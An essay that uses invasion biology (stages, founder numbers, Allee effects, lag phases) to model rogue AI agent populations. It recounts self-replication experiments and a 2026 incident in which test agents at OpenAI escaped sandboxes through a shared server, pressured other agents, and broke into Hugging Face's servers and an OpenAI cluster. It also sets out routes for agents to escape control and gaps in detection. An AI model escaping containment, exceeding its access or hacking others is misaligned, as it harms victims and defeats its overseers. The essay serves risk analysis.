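# Invasive species as a model for rogue AI populations

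## Biological invasions and the comparison with rogue AI

A biological invasion happens when people carry a species to a region it could not have reached by itself and the species then spreads there. Ships, farms, gardens and the pet trade have moved thousands of plants, animals and microbes. Most die out or survive only where people look after them. A few spread across whole countries, and invasion biology is the branch of ecology that studies why those few succeed. Since 2018 some writers have used its findings to think about AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them carry out tasks on computers by themselves. They worry that such agents could multiply on the internet with nobody in control. This worry drew far more attention in the summer of 2026, after agents being tested at the AI company OpenAI broke into another company's servers.

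Ecologists usually date the study of biological invasions to 1958, when the British zoologist Charles Elton published *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants*. Naturalists had noticed introduced species long before. Darwin, for example, remarked on the European cardoon covering great stretches of the South American plains. Elton brought such cases together and treated them as a single phenomenon whose causes could be studied.

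### The stages of an invasion

An introduced species is one that people have moved, on purpose or by accident, to a region it did not reach by itself. It becomes established once its population there sustains itself without further arrivals.

The word "invasive" is more troublesome, because ecologists and lawmakers use it differently. Ecologists mostly define it by spread. David Richardson and colleagues, who clarified the terminology for plants in 2000, suggested as a rough guide that a plant that travels by seed is invasive if it produces offspring more than about 100 metres from the parent plants in under 50 years. Law and policy also require harm. The executive order on invasive species that President Clinton signed in 1999 covers only alien species that harm the economy, the environment or human health, or are likely to. A harmless foreign wildflower that fills roadsides is therefore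 invasive to many ecologists but not under the order.

Most of the field now uses the scheme that Tim Blackburn and colleagues set out in *A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (2011). Zoologists had tended to describe invasions as a series of stages, and botanists as a series of barriers. The scheme combines the two by dividing an invasion into four stages (transport, introduction, establishment and spread), each with one or more barriers, any of which can stop a population.

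The coypu, a large South American rodent farmed for its fur, crossed all four barriers in Britain. The first barrier is geography, which the coypu crossed when fur farmers began importing it in 1929. The second is captivity or cultivation, in this case fences, and coypus escaped from many of the farms during the 1930s.

Establishment has two barriers, survival and reproduction, and most of the escapes here did not produce a wild colony. *The eradication of muskrats and coypus from Britain* (L. M. Gosling and S. J. Baker, 1989) records only two places where colonies formed, a sewage farm near Slough and the rivers of Norfolk. The Slough colony later disappeared. The Norfolk population counts as established because it bred and persisted after the fur farms closed around the start of the Second World War, when no new escapees were arriving to add to it.

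In the last stage, spread, a population must disperse and cope with new environments. Coypus spread along the waterways of East Anglia, and by around 1960 there were perhaps 200,000 of them. The very cold winter of 1962–63 killed most of them, but the population survived until trappers eradicated it in the 1980s.

### What would count as a rogue AI population

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls an AI agent rogue when no human or human organisation controls it. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), researchers at Harvard and the research arm of the Japanese telecoms company NTT, define an AI population in *Ecology of AI Agents* as a set of active AI systems that can try to add more active systems to the set. A new system counts as a member only once it is running and can help with later additions, so copying a model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work)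 onto another disk does not add a member. A controlling agent and the helpers it directs count as one member if they act as one system.

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents that no person controls and that can add more agents to itself. According to Crawley and Tanaka, the agents could run more agents on somebody else's account, install a freely available model on computers they have broken into, copy their own weights to outside machines, or recruit agents that are already running. The population loses agents when they run out of computing budget, lose access to a machine, or are found and shut down.

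Blackburn's stages carry over to this fairly well, if loosely.

| Stage | Barrier in biology | Nearest counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Geography | A developer trains a model and runs it on computers with some route to the internet |
| Introduction | Captivity or cultivation | Isolated test environments and other controls that keep agents away from outside systems |
| Establishment | Survival and reproduction | Holding computing power that nobody can switch off, and adding agents at least as fast as others drop out |
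| Spread | Dispersal and environment | Reaching more machines, and working on unfamiliar hardware against unfamiliar defences |

The second row does not apply to open-weight models. Their weights are public, so anyone with the hardware can run one, and nobody has to let it out first. These models resemble a plant sold at garden centres more than an animal kept on a fur farm.

### From METR's threat model to working demonstrations

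In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, excerpts and summarises. In METR's scenario, AI agents begin operating outside anyone's control and earn money, by fraud if need be. They spend it on computing hardware, which they might buy at retail or rent through shell companies, and use the hardware to run more agents, which earn more money. The agents run on hidden clusters of computers that the authorities cannot practically find and shut down. Once the population is large enough, it does serious damage.

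METR's staff had expected money to be a bottleneck until they estimated how much rogue agents could earn. Business email compromise is a scam in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. Agents with 5% of that market alone would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers. Its researchers disagreed about how likely agents with only the minimum abilities were to reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. They also did not treat the scenario as their most urgent problem. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR gave a dedicated test threshold for it a lower priority than measuring general autonomy.

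All of this was reasoning about what agents might do. The UK government's AI Security Institute first tested the component skills of self-replication with a suite called RepliBench. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues found that the five leading models of the day posed no credible threat of self-replication, but that they passed many of the individual tasks and were improving quickly.

That finding is now out of date. In May, Euronews (2026) reported an experiment by the American group Palisade Research in which models broke into test computers through security flaws Palisade had planted, copied themselves across and used the copies to attack the next machine. Anthropic's Claude Opus models completed the full cycle more than 80% of the time in some set-ups, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The same article quotes a sceptic,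 Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who called the result "more a worm with a planner attached". Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without help from users, have existed for decades.

The planner makes the difference, however, because an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of tricks and stops where they stop working. A month after Palisade's experiment, a team from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions put a worm driven by a publicly available model into an isolated network of Linux, Windows and smart-home machines. Wright (2026) reported in *A Fundamentally New Threat* that the worm worked out a separate attack for each target. A similar agent described in Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, completed the whole cycle of finding a weakness, exploiting it and copying itself about 37% of the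 time, with ready-made tools to help with the copying.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether small models could run on cheap devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried, which bears directly on the environmental barrier in Blackburn's last stage. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. Larger ones, starting with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, completed the entire cycle in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026. They estimated that such a population might take days to double, and thought it would be hard to stop because there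 would be no central point to switch off. Anthropic did not build a fully autonomous replicator, and the security in these tests was fairly lax, as Wright (2026) pointed out in *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a 'Digital Slime Mold'*.

By late 2026, researchers had demonstrated the copying part of METR's sequence several times, always on machines they had set up for the purpose. No one had comparably demonstrated the earning, hiding or growing parts.

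### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The subject became famous through the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry, rather than through a replication experiment. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), appeared on 26 August, as did the report of an outside inquiry by two METR researchers and one from the safety group Redwood Research. That report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and a dump of the agents' messages to each other.

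OpenAI was running its agents through ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. There were 198 exercises that none of its models had ever solved, including some that were impossible because they contained errors. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open internet access. But the sandboxes all fetched software from one shared server, and agents discovered they could leave notes for each other there.

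On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible exercise used the server to ask for help. More than 50 others joined in within a few hours. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message board.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. Recruiters sought out agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own exercises but teach the group something. The agents settled on signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work. This did not always succeed, and OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause.

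On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. Over the next three days about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. A few explicitly refused, saying it was wrong.

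The two accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they had already found a way to produce the right answers and assumed the scorer would reject answers they had not obtained legitimately. The scorer made no such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers days earlier.

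The first note between agents dates from 12 May, during a training run. In late May, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access, but the people who later handled security did not learn of its significance. When the agents' traffic crashed the shared server on 4 July, staff rebuilt it and wiped the board without realising what it was. The agents had a new board running by 8 July. An alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first note, set off a proper investigation, and the next day OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. By then, about nine days had passed since the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face had already cut the intruders off and announced the break-in. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for trouble, but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would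 have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI's account describes no agent reproducing by copying a model's weights to another computer or starting new agents there. The group grew because OpenAI kept launching agents, including new batches on 10 and 11 July whose members found the board and joined. Early on 12 July a large share of the runs ended at once, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine, and activity fell. Crawley and Tanaka count the incident as a case of adding members by recruiting systems that were already running, which is fair under their definition. In Blackburn's terms, though, the agents escaped captivity but never established themselves. Unlike the Norfolk coypus, which outlived the fur farms, these agents depended on OpenAI for every new arrival, and none is known to have outlasted its run. However, the outside inquiry covered events only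 up to 13 July. Agents went on to gain full control of an OpenAI research cluster by the 19th, and the evidence for that last week is OpenAI's own.

Some specialists dislike calling any of this "rogue". In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story, the Columbia computer scientist Vishal Misra argues that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do inside badly secured sandboxes. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne calls the hack negligence. They are probably right about the negligence. But METR defines "rogue" by who is in control, so an agent can be rogue without having purposes of its own, just as a coypu can escape through a badly mended fence without having an agenda.

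### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, gives these events separate names. Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to a system, as human criminals do every day. Breaking out means getting past the controls around the agent itself. The July agents did both. Sourbut classed his other two types, full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from inside, as hypothetical as of 9 October 2026.

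In the Associated Press story, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, describes how an AI agent could fully escape its developer's control. The agent would arrange to run on a cloud provider's hardware, either paying for it or adding the charges to the bill of a customer who does not notice. The developer could then no longer turn it off, and the agent would hack or buy access to more machines. This corresponds to the step from introduction to establishment in a biological invasion.

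A possible counterexample appeared a week after Sourbut's article. Landymore (2026), in *Rogue AI Swarm Responds to Reporter's Questions*, described how a New York Times reporter had "interviewed" a swarm of Chinese AI agents that had gone rogue. If those agents were paying for or stealing their own computing power, out of reach of whoever launched them, then full escape has happened. That remains unproven, because agents could answer an interviewer's questions just as readily from a server their owner could still shut down, and what they say about their own situation is poor evidence.

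However, it would be rash to rely too heavily on the lack of a confirmed case. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that AI companies tightened their containment quickly after the summer, while their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind. OpenAI took 68 days to understand what was happening on its own server. A small group of agents on strangers' television boxes would be much harder to detect.

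### Who has made the comparison, and why

The World Economic Forum seems to have been the first to compare rogue AI with biological invasions. One of the short what-if scenarios in its *Global Risks Report* for 2018 imagined "AI weeds", simple algorithms that proliferate until they choke the internet. The scenario was meant to show that AI need not be superintelligent to cause trouble, just as weeds can ruin a field without being clever.

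Little work followed for some years. In April 2026, evolutionary biologists took up the theme in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, focusing on how natural selection might change AI systems that copy themselves. In August, Clark predicted in his newsletter that the internet would come to resemble a complex ecology of attacking and defending agents.

The incident brought the idea to general readers. Six days after the two August reports, TIME published *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026). Perrigo took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that an AI escape could be coming soon and proposed invasive species as a way to understand the risk. In October, Anthropic instead compared a population spread over household devices to a "digital slime mold".

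Also in October, Crawley and Tanaka sought a more exact account by adapting a standard ecological equation for population growth to AI agents that help each other break into computers. They found that a group too small to sustain itself could start growing rapidly once it passed a critical size, even if no member became more capable. They call this a toy theory, meant to provide shared terms rather than numerical predictions. Based on it, they recommend that developers enlarge groups of agents gradually, in controlled settings, and measure how the group's hacking ability grows with its size. According to this theory, finding a handful of agents harmless in tests would be little evidence that ten thousand would be harmless too.

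## Why most introductions fail: founder numbers and critical population size

Crawley and Tanaka derived a critical population size for AI agents. Ecologists have long used the same idea to help explain why so many introductions fail. Most of the other failures result from bad luck or unsuitable surroundings. The failure rate is hard to establish, and the best-known estimate is probably too high.

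### The tens rule

The British ecologist Mark Williamson developed the tens rule in the 1980s and 1990s. According to the rule, about 10% of the species that people bring into a country get into the wild, about 10% of those establish themselves, and about 10% of the established species become pests, so a thousand imported species yield about one pest. Williamson meant 10% loosely and accepted anything between 5% and 20% at each step.

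Vertebrates become invasive far more often than the tens rule predicts. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, looked at all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. People had taken about 5% of these species across the Atlantic. Roughly half of those established themselves, and roughly half of the established species went on to spread. So about one in four introduced species became invasive, compared with the one in a hundred the rule predicts.

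Seven years later, Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) gathered 74 published tests of the rule in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*. They used Williamson's generous range, so a rate from 5% to 20% counted as support for the rule and only a rate above 25% counted against it. Even so, only 28% of the tests supported the rule. It did better for plants and invertebrates than for vertebrates, but no more than half of the tests supported it in either group.

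The rule began with plants, and it now looks too low for them as well. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, point out that the original analysis concentrated on small groups of plant species in Great Britain and Australia. Their database covers more than 12,000 species. According to *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary from their climate research centre, NE CASC, an average of 17% to 25% of established foreign plants became invasive, with rates ranging from 7.2% on some mainlands to 33% on tropical islands.

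The ecologist Daniel Simberloff and his co-authors argue that many failed introductions are never reported, so the recorded success rate is too high, an objection that applies to nearly all these figures. This must be true of accidental arrivals, since nobody counts the seeds that fall out of a grain ship and rot. It should matter less for deliberate releases, which people tended to write down, although Simberloff's evidence comes from birds in Hawaii and Britain, where many releases were deliberate. In one global data set on birds, 744 of 1,466 introductions (51%) failed, according to *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*, a mathematical study of how populations spread. Counting unrecorded failures could make that rate much higher.

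The success rate at a single stage of invasion ranges from about 7% to about 50%, depending on the kind of organism and the place. These figures shouldn't be used to estimate a failure rate for AI agents. The reasons introductions fail are more useful, and the one ecologists have studied most is having too few founders.

### Propagule pressure

Propagule pressure is the number of individuals that people introduce. It rises when they release more individuals at once (propagule size) or release them more often (propagule number). It affects establishment so consistently that some ecologists treat it as the null model of invasions, the explanation to try before any other.

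*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) pooled 56 studies of plants, invertebrates and vertebrates and found that, overall, larger founding groups were clearly more likely to establish. The best evidence comes from 11 experiments in which researchers released groups of different sizes and recorded which ones lasted. A tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11, with a plausible range of 7 to 18.5. Because this multiplies the odds rather than the probability, if 10 founders had a 10% chance of establishing, 100 founders would have about a 55% chance.

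Most of the difference arose between 10 and 100 individuals. Groups near the bottom of that range usually failed, while those near the top usually succeeded. Cassey and colleagues found an effect of similar strength in small field plots and worldwide surveys, and in experiments and historical records. It was weaker for plants than for animals. It was also weaker in analyses that accounted for other factors, which suggests that effects attributed to founder numbers are sometimes caused by something else, such as how fast a species breeds.

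Much of the historical evidence concerns birds, because nineteenth-century settlers released them on purpose and often kept count. In New Zealand, clubs called acclimatisation societies imported many European birds. Critics suspected that repeated analysis of these New Zealand records made the effect of founder numbers look more general than it is.

In 2019, the ecologists Moulton and Cropper argued that the number of founders made no difference to success across 832 bird introductions worldwide. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* (2020) and found that founder numbers did matter. In one of their two tests, Moulton and Cropper had used only releases of 2 to 10 birds, nearly all of which are too small to do well. In the other, they had sorted the releases into 38 size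 classes, some holding 4 releases and some more than 200, and had badly miscalculated the margins of error. For a class in which 64 of 227 releases succeeded, their chart put the success rate anywhere from below zero to almost 100%, when the correct range is 23% to 34%.

Cause and effect might also be reversed. If settlers sent more birds wherever the first ones did well, the successful introductions would end up with the largest totals. Blackburn and colleagues reply that earlier work found no consistent tendency to do this, and that larger releases also succeeded more often among birds released all at once. I think their reply is convincing, especially since reverse causation can't explain the experimental results.

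Founder numbers had a real but modest effect in the bird records. Once Blackburn and colleagues allowed for differences between bird families and between places, a tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of success by about 2.6, well short of the elevenfold increase in the experiments. Founder numbers explained about an eighth of the variation in outcomes, and adding the kind of bird and the place brought this to nearly half. Many releases failed because people had put the birds somewhere they could not live, however many were released.

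Individual cases can be baffling. The 35 pairs of starlings released around Portland, Oregon, in 1889 and 1892 evidently died out, because the next record of the species in Oregon dates from 1943, according to *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds* (2014). Starlings are now abundant throughout the United States. By contrast, five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905, and within three decades their descendants had overrun much of Europe.

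### Why small groups die out by chance

A small group can die out by chance alone, even in suitable habitat. In the simplest case, each individual independently gives birth at rate b and dies at rate d, with b greater than d, so the population grows on average. Let x be the probability that a single founder's line eventually dies out.

The next thing to happen to the founder is either its death, with probability d/(b + d), or a birth, with probability b/(b + d). If it dies, the line is finished. If it gives birth, there are two individuals, and both of their lines must die out, which has probability x². Therefore:

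x = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × x²

This equation has two solutions, x = 1 and x = d/b. The second applies when births outpace deaths, because a growing population has some chance of lasting. A population with N founders is lost only if all N lines die out, which has probability (d/b)^N.

Suppose the birth rate is 10% above the death rate, with b = 1.1 and d = 1.0. A single founder's line then dies out about 91% of the time. Ten founders fail about 39% of the time, and 50 founders only about 0.9%. More than half of the improvement comes with the first ten founders. In the experiments it came later, mostly between 10 and 100 founders. The margin between births and deaths also matters. At b = 1.02, ten founders fail about 82% of the time, 50 about 37% and 100 about 14%, which is closer to the experimental pattern. If births outnumber deaths two to one, five founders fail only about 3% of the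 time, which makes the success of the Prague muskrats less surprising, since muskrats breed fast.

Where deaths outnumber births, a population dies out however many founders it has. The formula assumes that individuals live and die independently, but a hard winter kills many animals at once, so real populations need more founders than the formula suggests.

The same calculation works for AI agents that operate alone, with new agents as births and shutdowns as deaths. If births outpace deaths by 10%, a single escaped agent and any agents descended from it would still most likely die out. But ten separate escapes would have about a 61% chance of starting at least one population that lasts. All ten would fail the other 39% of the time, even though the agents are capable of sustained growth, so a run of failed escapes would be weak reassurance.

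### The Allee effect

Many animals do worse in a pair than in a crowd, which that calculation does not account for. In 1932 the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee and his colleague Edith Bowen found that goldfish in water poisoned with colloidal silver survived longer in groups than alone. Ecologists now call it an Allee effect whenever individuals do worse, on average, because the population is small. They may fail to find mates, for example, or have too few companions to keep watch for predators.

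A common way to write this as an equation is:

dN/dt = rN × (N/A − 1) × (1 − N/K)

The left side is the rate at which the population changes. N is the current population, r scales the rate of change, K is the largest population the place can support, and A is the critical size. When N is below A, the first bracket is negative and the population shrinks. When N is between A and K, the population grows. If A is 50 and K is 1,000, a group of 40 dies out, while a group of 60 of the same animals in the same place grows towards 1,000.

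An Allee effect is strong if populations below a critical size shrink. In a weak one, small populations grow more slowly than larger ones but still grow, so there is no critical size.

The spongy moth, a European species whose caterpillars strip trees in North America, shows a strong Allee effect. The females cannot fly and must attract males by scent. Where moths are scarce, many females never mate, and small colonies tend to die out on their own. In 2007, Patrick Tobin and colleagues estimated the critical density from trap records and found that it varied by region and year. Smooth cordgrass, which has invaded Willapa Bay in Washington State, comes closer to a weak Allee effect. Isolated plants catch little pollen and set few seeds, and Heather Davis and colleagues showed in 2004 that adding pollen by hand raised their seed production. But a lone plant can also spread by underground stems,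 so it can keep growing without neighbours.

With an Allee effect, the impact of propagule pressure depends on how many individuals arrive together, as well as on the total. In the founder calculation, 60 individuals have the same chance of starting a population whether they arrive together or one at a time. But if an Allee effect sets a critical size of 50, 60 arriving together will probably establish a population, while 60 arriving singly over many years will probably all fail.

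### Crawley and Tanaka's model of AI populations

Crawley and Tanaka's model compares additions to a population of agents with losses from it. The model divides time into rounds, each as long as an average attempt to add agents. In every round, a fraction μ of the agents drops out.

Suppose first that the agents work alone. Each makes one attempt per round, which succeeds with probability q and adds κ agents on average when it does. A population of N agents then gains κqN and loses μN:

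Change per round = N × (κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if it is smaller. N has no bearing on which of these happens, because doubling the number of agents doubles the additions and the losses alike. Independent agents therefore have no critical population size. Ten thousand agents that are individually too weak to sustain themselves decline at the same percentage rate as ten. (The equation describes averages, so small groups also run the risk of dying out by chance.)

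Now suppose that all N agents join in a single attempt, and that its probability of success, p(N), rises with the size of the group. Crawley and Tanaka assume that one success allows every agent in the group to add κ more:

Change per round = N × (κp(N) − μ)

A small group may have a success rate below μ/κ and shrink, while a larger group of identical agents has a rate above it and grows. This is a strong Allee effect. In animals it can arise because a small group has too few mates or lookouts, and here it arises because a small group has too little pooled hacking ability.

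To work out how quickly p(N) rises, they treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore, so the work grows exponentially with depth. They assume that each extra bit of depth turns a fixed share of the remaining failures into successes, and that twice as many agents do twice as much useful searching. It follows that doubling the group multiplies its probability of failure by 2^(−β), where β measures how much the agents gain from collaborating. The critical size is then:

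N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

N_ref is the size of a tested group, p_ref is that group's success rate, and p_crit is μ/κ, the success rate at which additions balance losses.

In their example, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of attempts but needs 20% to break even, so it shrinks. The break-even rate would be 20% if a tenth of the agents dropped out each round and each success added one agent for every two in the group. With β set at 0.035, doubling the group reduces its failure rate by only about 2.4%. The success rate reaches 20% at about 463 agents, and any larger group grows.

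The figure of 463 is an illustration, and small changes in β change it greatly. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to results that OpenAI had published for GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of whether agents can exploit known software flaws. They got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning GPT-5.6 Sol was allowed. With everything else in the example unchanged, these values give critical sizes from about 1,780 agents down to about 88. Each fit uses only three group sizes (1, 4 and 16 agents), and the benchmark does not test whether agents can add members to a population. Crawley and Tanaka use the fits only to check that the data do not contradict the model.

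Several of the assumptions favour growth. One is that computers, credentials and recruitable agents never run short, so a population above the critical size grows without limit. Another is that the fraction of agents lost stays constant however large the group becomes, although a large group is probably easier to notice. For example, traffic from OpenAI's agents crashed a shared server in July, though the staff didn't understand what it meant. A third is that the mix of models and tools stays the same as the population grows.

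Crawley and Tanaka test the assumption that useful work grows in proportion to the number of agents. If agents duplicate some of each other's searches, the critical size in one version of the example rises from 463 to 1,714. If a bottleneck, such as a shared communication channel, caps the group's useful work, the critical size is about 550, but with a slightly lower β every population declines. If crowding makes large groups worse at the task, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

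The most important assumption may be that a success adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. This is reasonable if the agents have broken into a large cloud account, where each of them can start others, but much less so if they have broken into a household device with room for one more agent. If each success added a fixed number of agents instead, a larger group in the example would gain fewer agents per member, and the takeoff would disappear.

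Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that the model does not show that any existing population of agents is near a critical size, or even that current systems have one. Finding out would require measurements of large groups, and few such measurements exist. They cite one study in which success at reproducing software rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, but its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents.

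Because of this gap, they want developers to enlarge groups of agents gradually, which they call population pacing. A developer would keep its deployments below the estimated critical size and repeat the measurements for each new generation of models, because the critical size falls as agents become more capable. In the worked example, raising the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15% would cut the critical size from 463 to about 90.

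The proposal seems sensible even if the formula is wrong, since it would show whether large groups can do things that small ones cannot. Estimating the threshold would be much harder. A developer can measure p(N) in a laboratory, but μ depends on how quickly strangers across the internet notice and remove the agents.

### What tests of self-replication have measured

RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's test suite from 2025, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the developer's systems, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it running there for a long time. Black and colleagues tested five models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and the hardest versions of 9. Models could rent cloud computers and extract weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass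 the identity checks that banks and cloud companies impose, and to set up copies that would keep running.

A model passed if it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, which is a lenient test of whether a population could sustain itself. If the tries are independent, a success rate of about 7% per try is enough to pass. Whether that rate could sustain a population depends on how quickly agents disappear.

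In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether 32 AI systems could carry out the whole process of copying themselves. They gave each system ten trials and told it to make a running copy of itself on a second virtual machine, but did not explain how. A trial succeeded if the copy ran by itself and answered a greeting. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and the best succeeded in 70% of trials. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30%.

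OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on related tasks and judged the risk minimal. Pan and colleagues think those tests failed to draw out what the models could do. They may be right, but they made the job easier in their own test by supplying the second machine, with a suitable processor and the credentials to use it, so no system had to find, buy or steal anything.

The 2026 experiments removed some of this help. In Palisade Research's tests, for example, the models had to break into the next computer before they could copy themselves to it. But nobody in these experiments was trying to remove the copies.

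This is the main reason that making one copy does not count as establishment. In Crawley and Tanaka's terms, a replication test measures something like q, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but growth also depends on how quickly agents are lost. If each attempt had a 70% chance of adding one agent, the population would grow only if fewer than 70% of agents disappeared in the time an attempt takes. The Fudan experiment did not measure such losses, because the researchers left each copy alone until the trial ended and then deleted it along with the original.

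Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory did include losses in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They put agents in charge of a service running on a computer cluster, while an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service. They told the agents to keep the service available, without telling them to replicate. The lasting solution was to set up a separate installation that the shutdowns would not reach.

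Of the 21 model variants tested, 18 launched new copies in some trials, but only 7 managed the separate installation. The most successful, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 70% of trials. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B launched copies in 80% of trials but never managed the separate installation. In one trial it repeatedly raised the number of copies inside the original installation to nine, and the number kept falling. These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. Still, a population needs agents that can keep copies running as well as make them, and an agent can be good at making copies but bad at keeping them.

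## Delays between arrival and rapid growth

Even a population that survives its early losses can stay small for a long time. The lag phase is the period between establishment and rapid growth or spread, and for some introduced plants it seems to have lasted more than a century. Lags make newcomers hard to judge, because a species that will never spread much and one that will overrun a region in fifty years can look the same at first. Better statistics suggest that about a third of invading plants go through a lag phase, rather than nearly all of them, as ecologists used to think.

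### How long lags last

One of the longest average delays, 147 years, comes from Berlin and Brandenburg. Kowarik (1995), in *Sind nichteinheimische Pflanzenarten ein Problem für den Naturschutz?* ("Are non-native plant species a problem for nature conservation?"), compared the year people first planted each foreign tree or shrub with the year it first spread by itself. He could date the start of spread for 184 of the 210 such species that had begun to spread there since 1780. Brändle and Brandl (2012), in *The time lag between introduction and escape from cultivation*, used his dates for 53 species, whose delays ranged from 29 years for the American black cherry to 415 for the peach.

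Most researchers measure the lag phase from a plant's first appearance in the wild to the start of its rapid growth in numbers. Kowarik's figure of 147 years instead measures how long trees grew in parks and gardens before escaping, a period that ends roughly when the usual lag phase begins.

Botanists measure the later delay using herbaria, which are collections of dried and dated plant specimens. As a species spreads, collectors should come across it more often. Aikio, Duncan and Hulme (2010), in *Lag-phases in alien plant invasions*, tracked the cumulative number of specimens for each of 105 New Zealand weeds and looked for the point where it began to rise faster, allowing for changes in how much botanists collected overall. Nearly all the weeds had a lag, which averaged 20 to 30 years. Only 4% of species had one longer than 40 years.

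However, the largest analysis so far, *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase* (Robeck, Essl and colleagues, 2024), found a lag in only 35% of the 5,711 histories it examined, which covered 3,505 plant species in nine regions, from Madagascar to the United States. The lags averaged about 40 years, and the longest, for the sycamore in Britain, was 320 years. Of the 1,292 species that had gone wild in more than one region, 12% lagged everywhere, 30% lagged nowhere and 58% lagged in only some regions. A plant's record in one region is therefore a poor guide to how long it will lag in another.

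Less is known about animals. Aagaard and Lockwood (2013) found lags of 8 to 39 years in 15 of 17 introduced bird species in Hawaii.

### Why tests for lags can mislead

Much of the difference between "nearly all" and 35% comes from the statistical methods. Hyndman, Mesgaran and Cousens (2015), in *Statistical issues with using herbarium data for the estimation of invasion lag-phases*, reanalysed the New Zealand records and a set from the American Midwest that Daniel Larkin had studied. The share of histories with a lag fell from at least 95% to 28% in New Zealand, and from 77% to 40% in the Midwest.

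The earlier studies had worked with running totals. Each year's total contains all the previous years' specimens, so a chance error in 1900 carries over into every later point. The standard tests assume that errors are independent, which made them much too confident that a bend was real. Hyndman and colleagues instead modelled each year's specimens separately. In their model, the expected number of specimens of a species in year t is:

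N_t × e^f(t)

N_t is the number of specimens of all foreign plants that botanists collected in year t, and f(t) tracks how common the species is. The species has a lag if f(t) stays flat until some year and then rises. Robeck and colleagues used a version of the same method.

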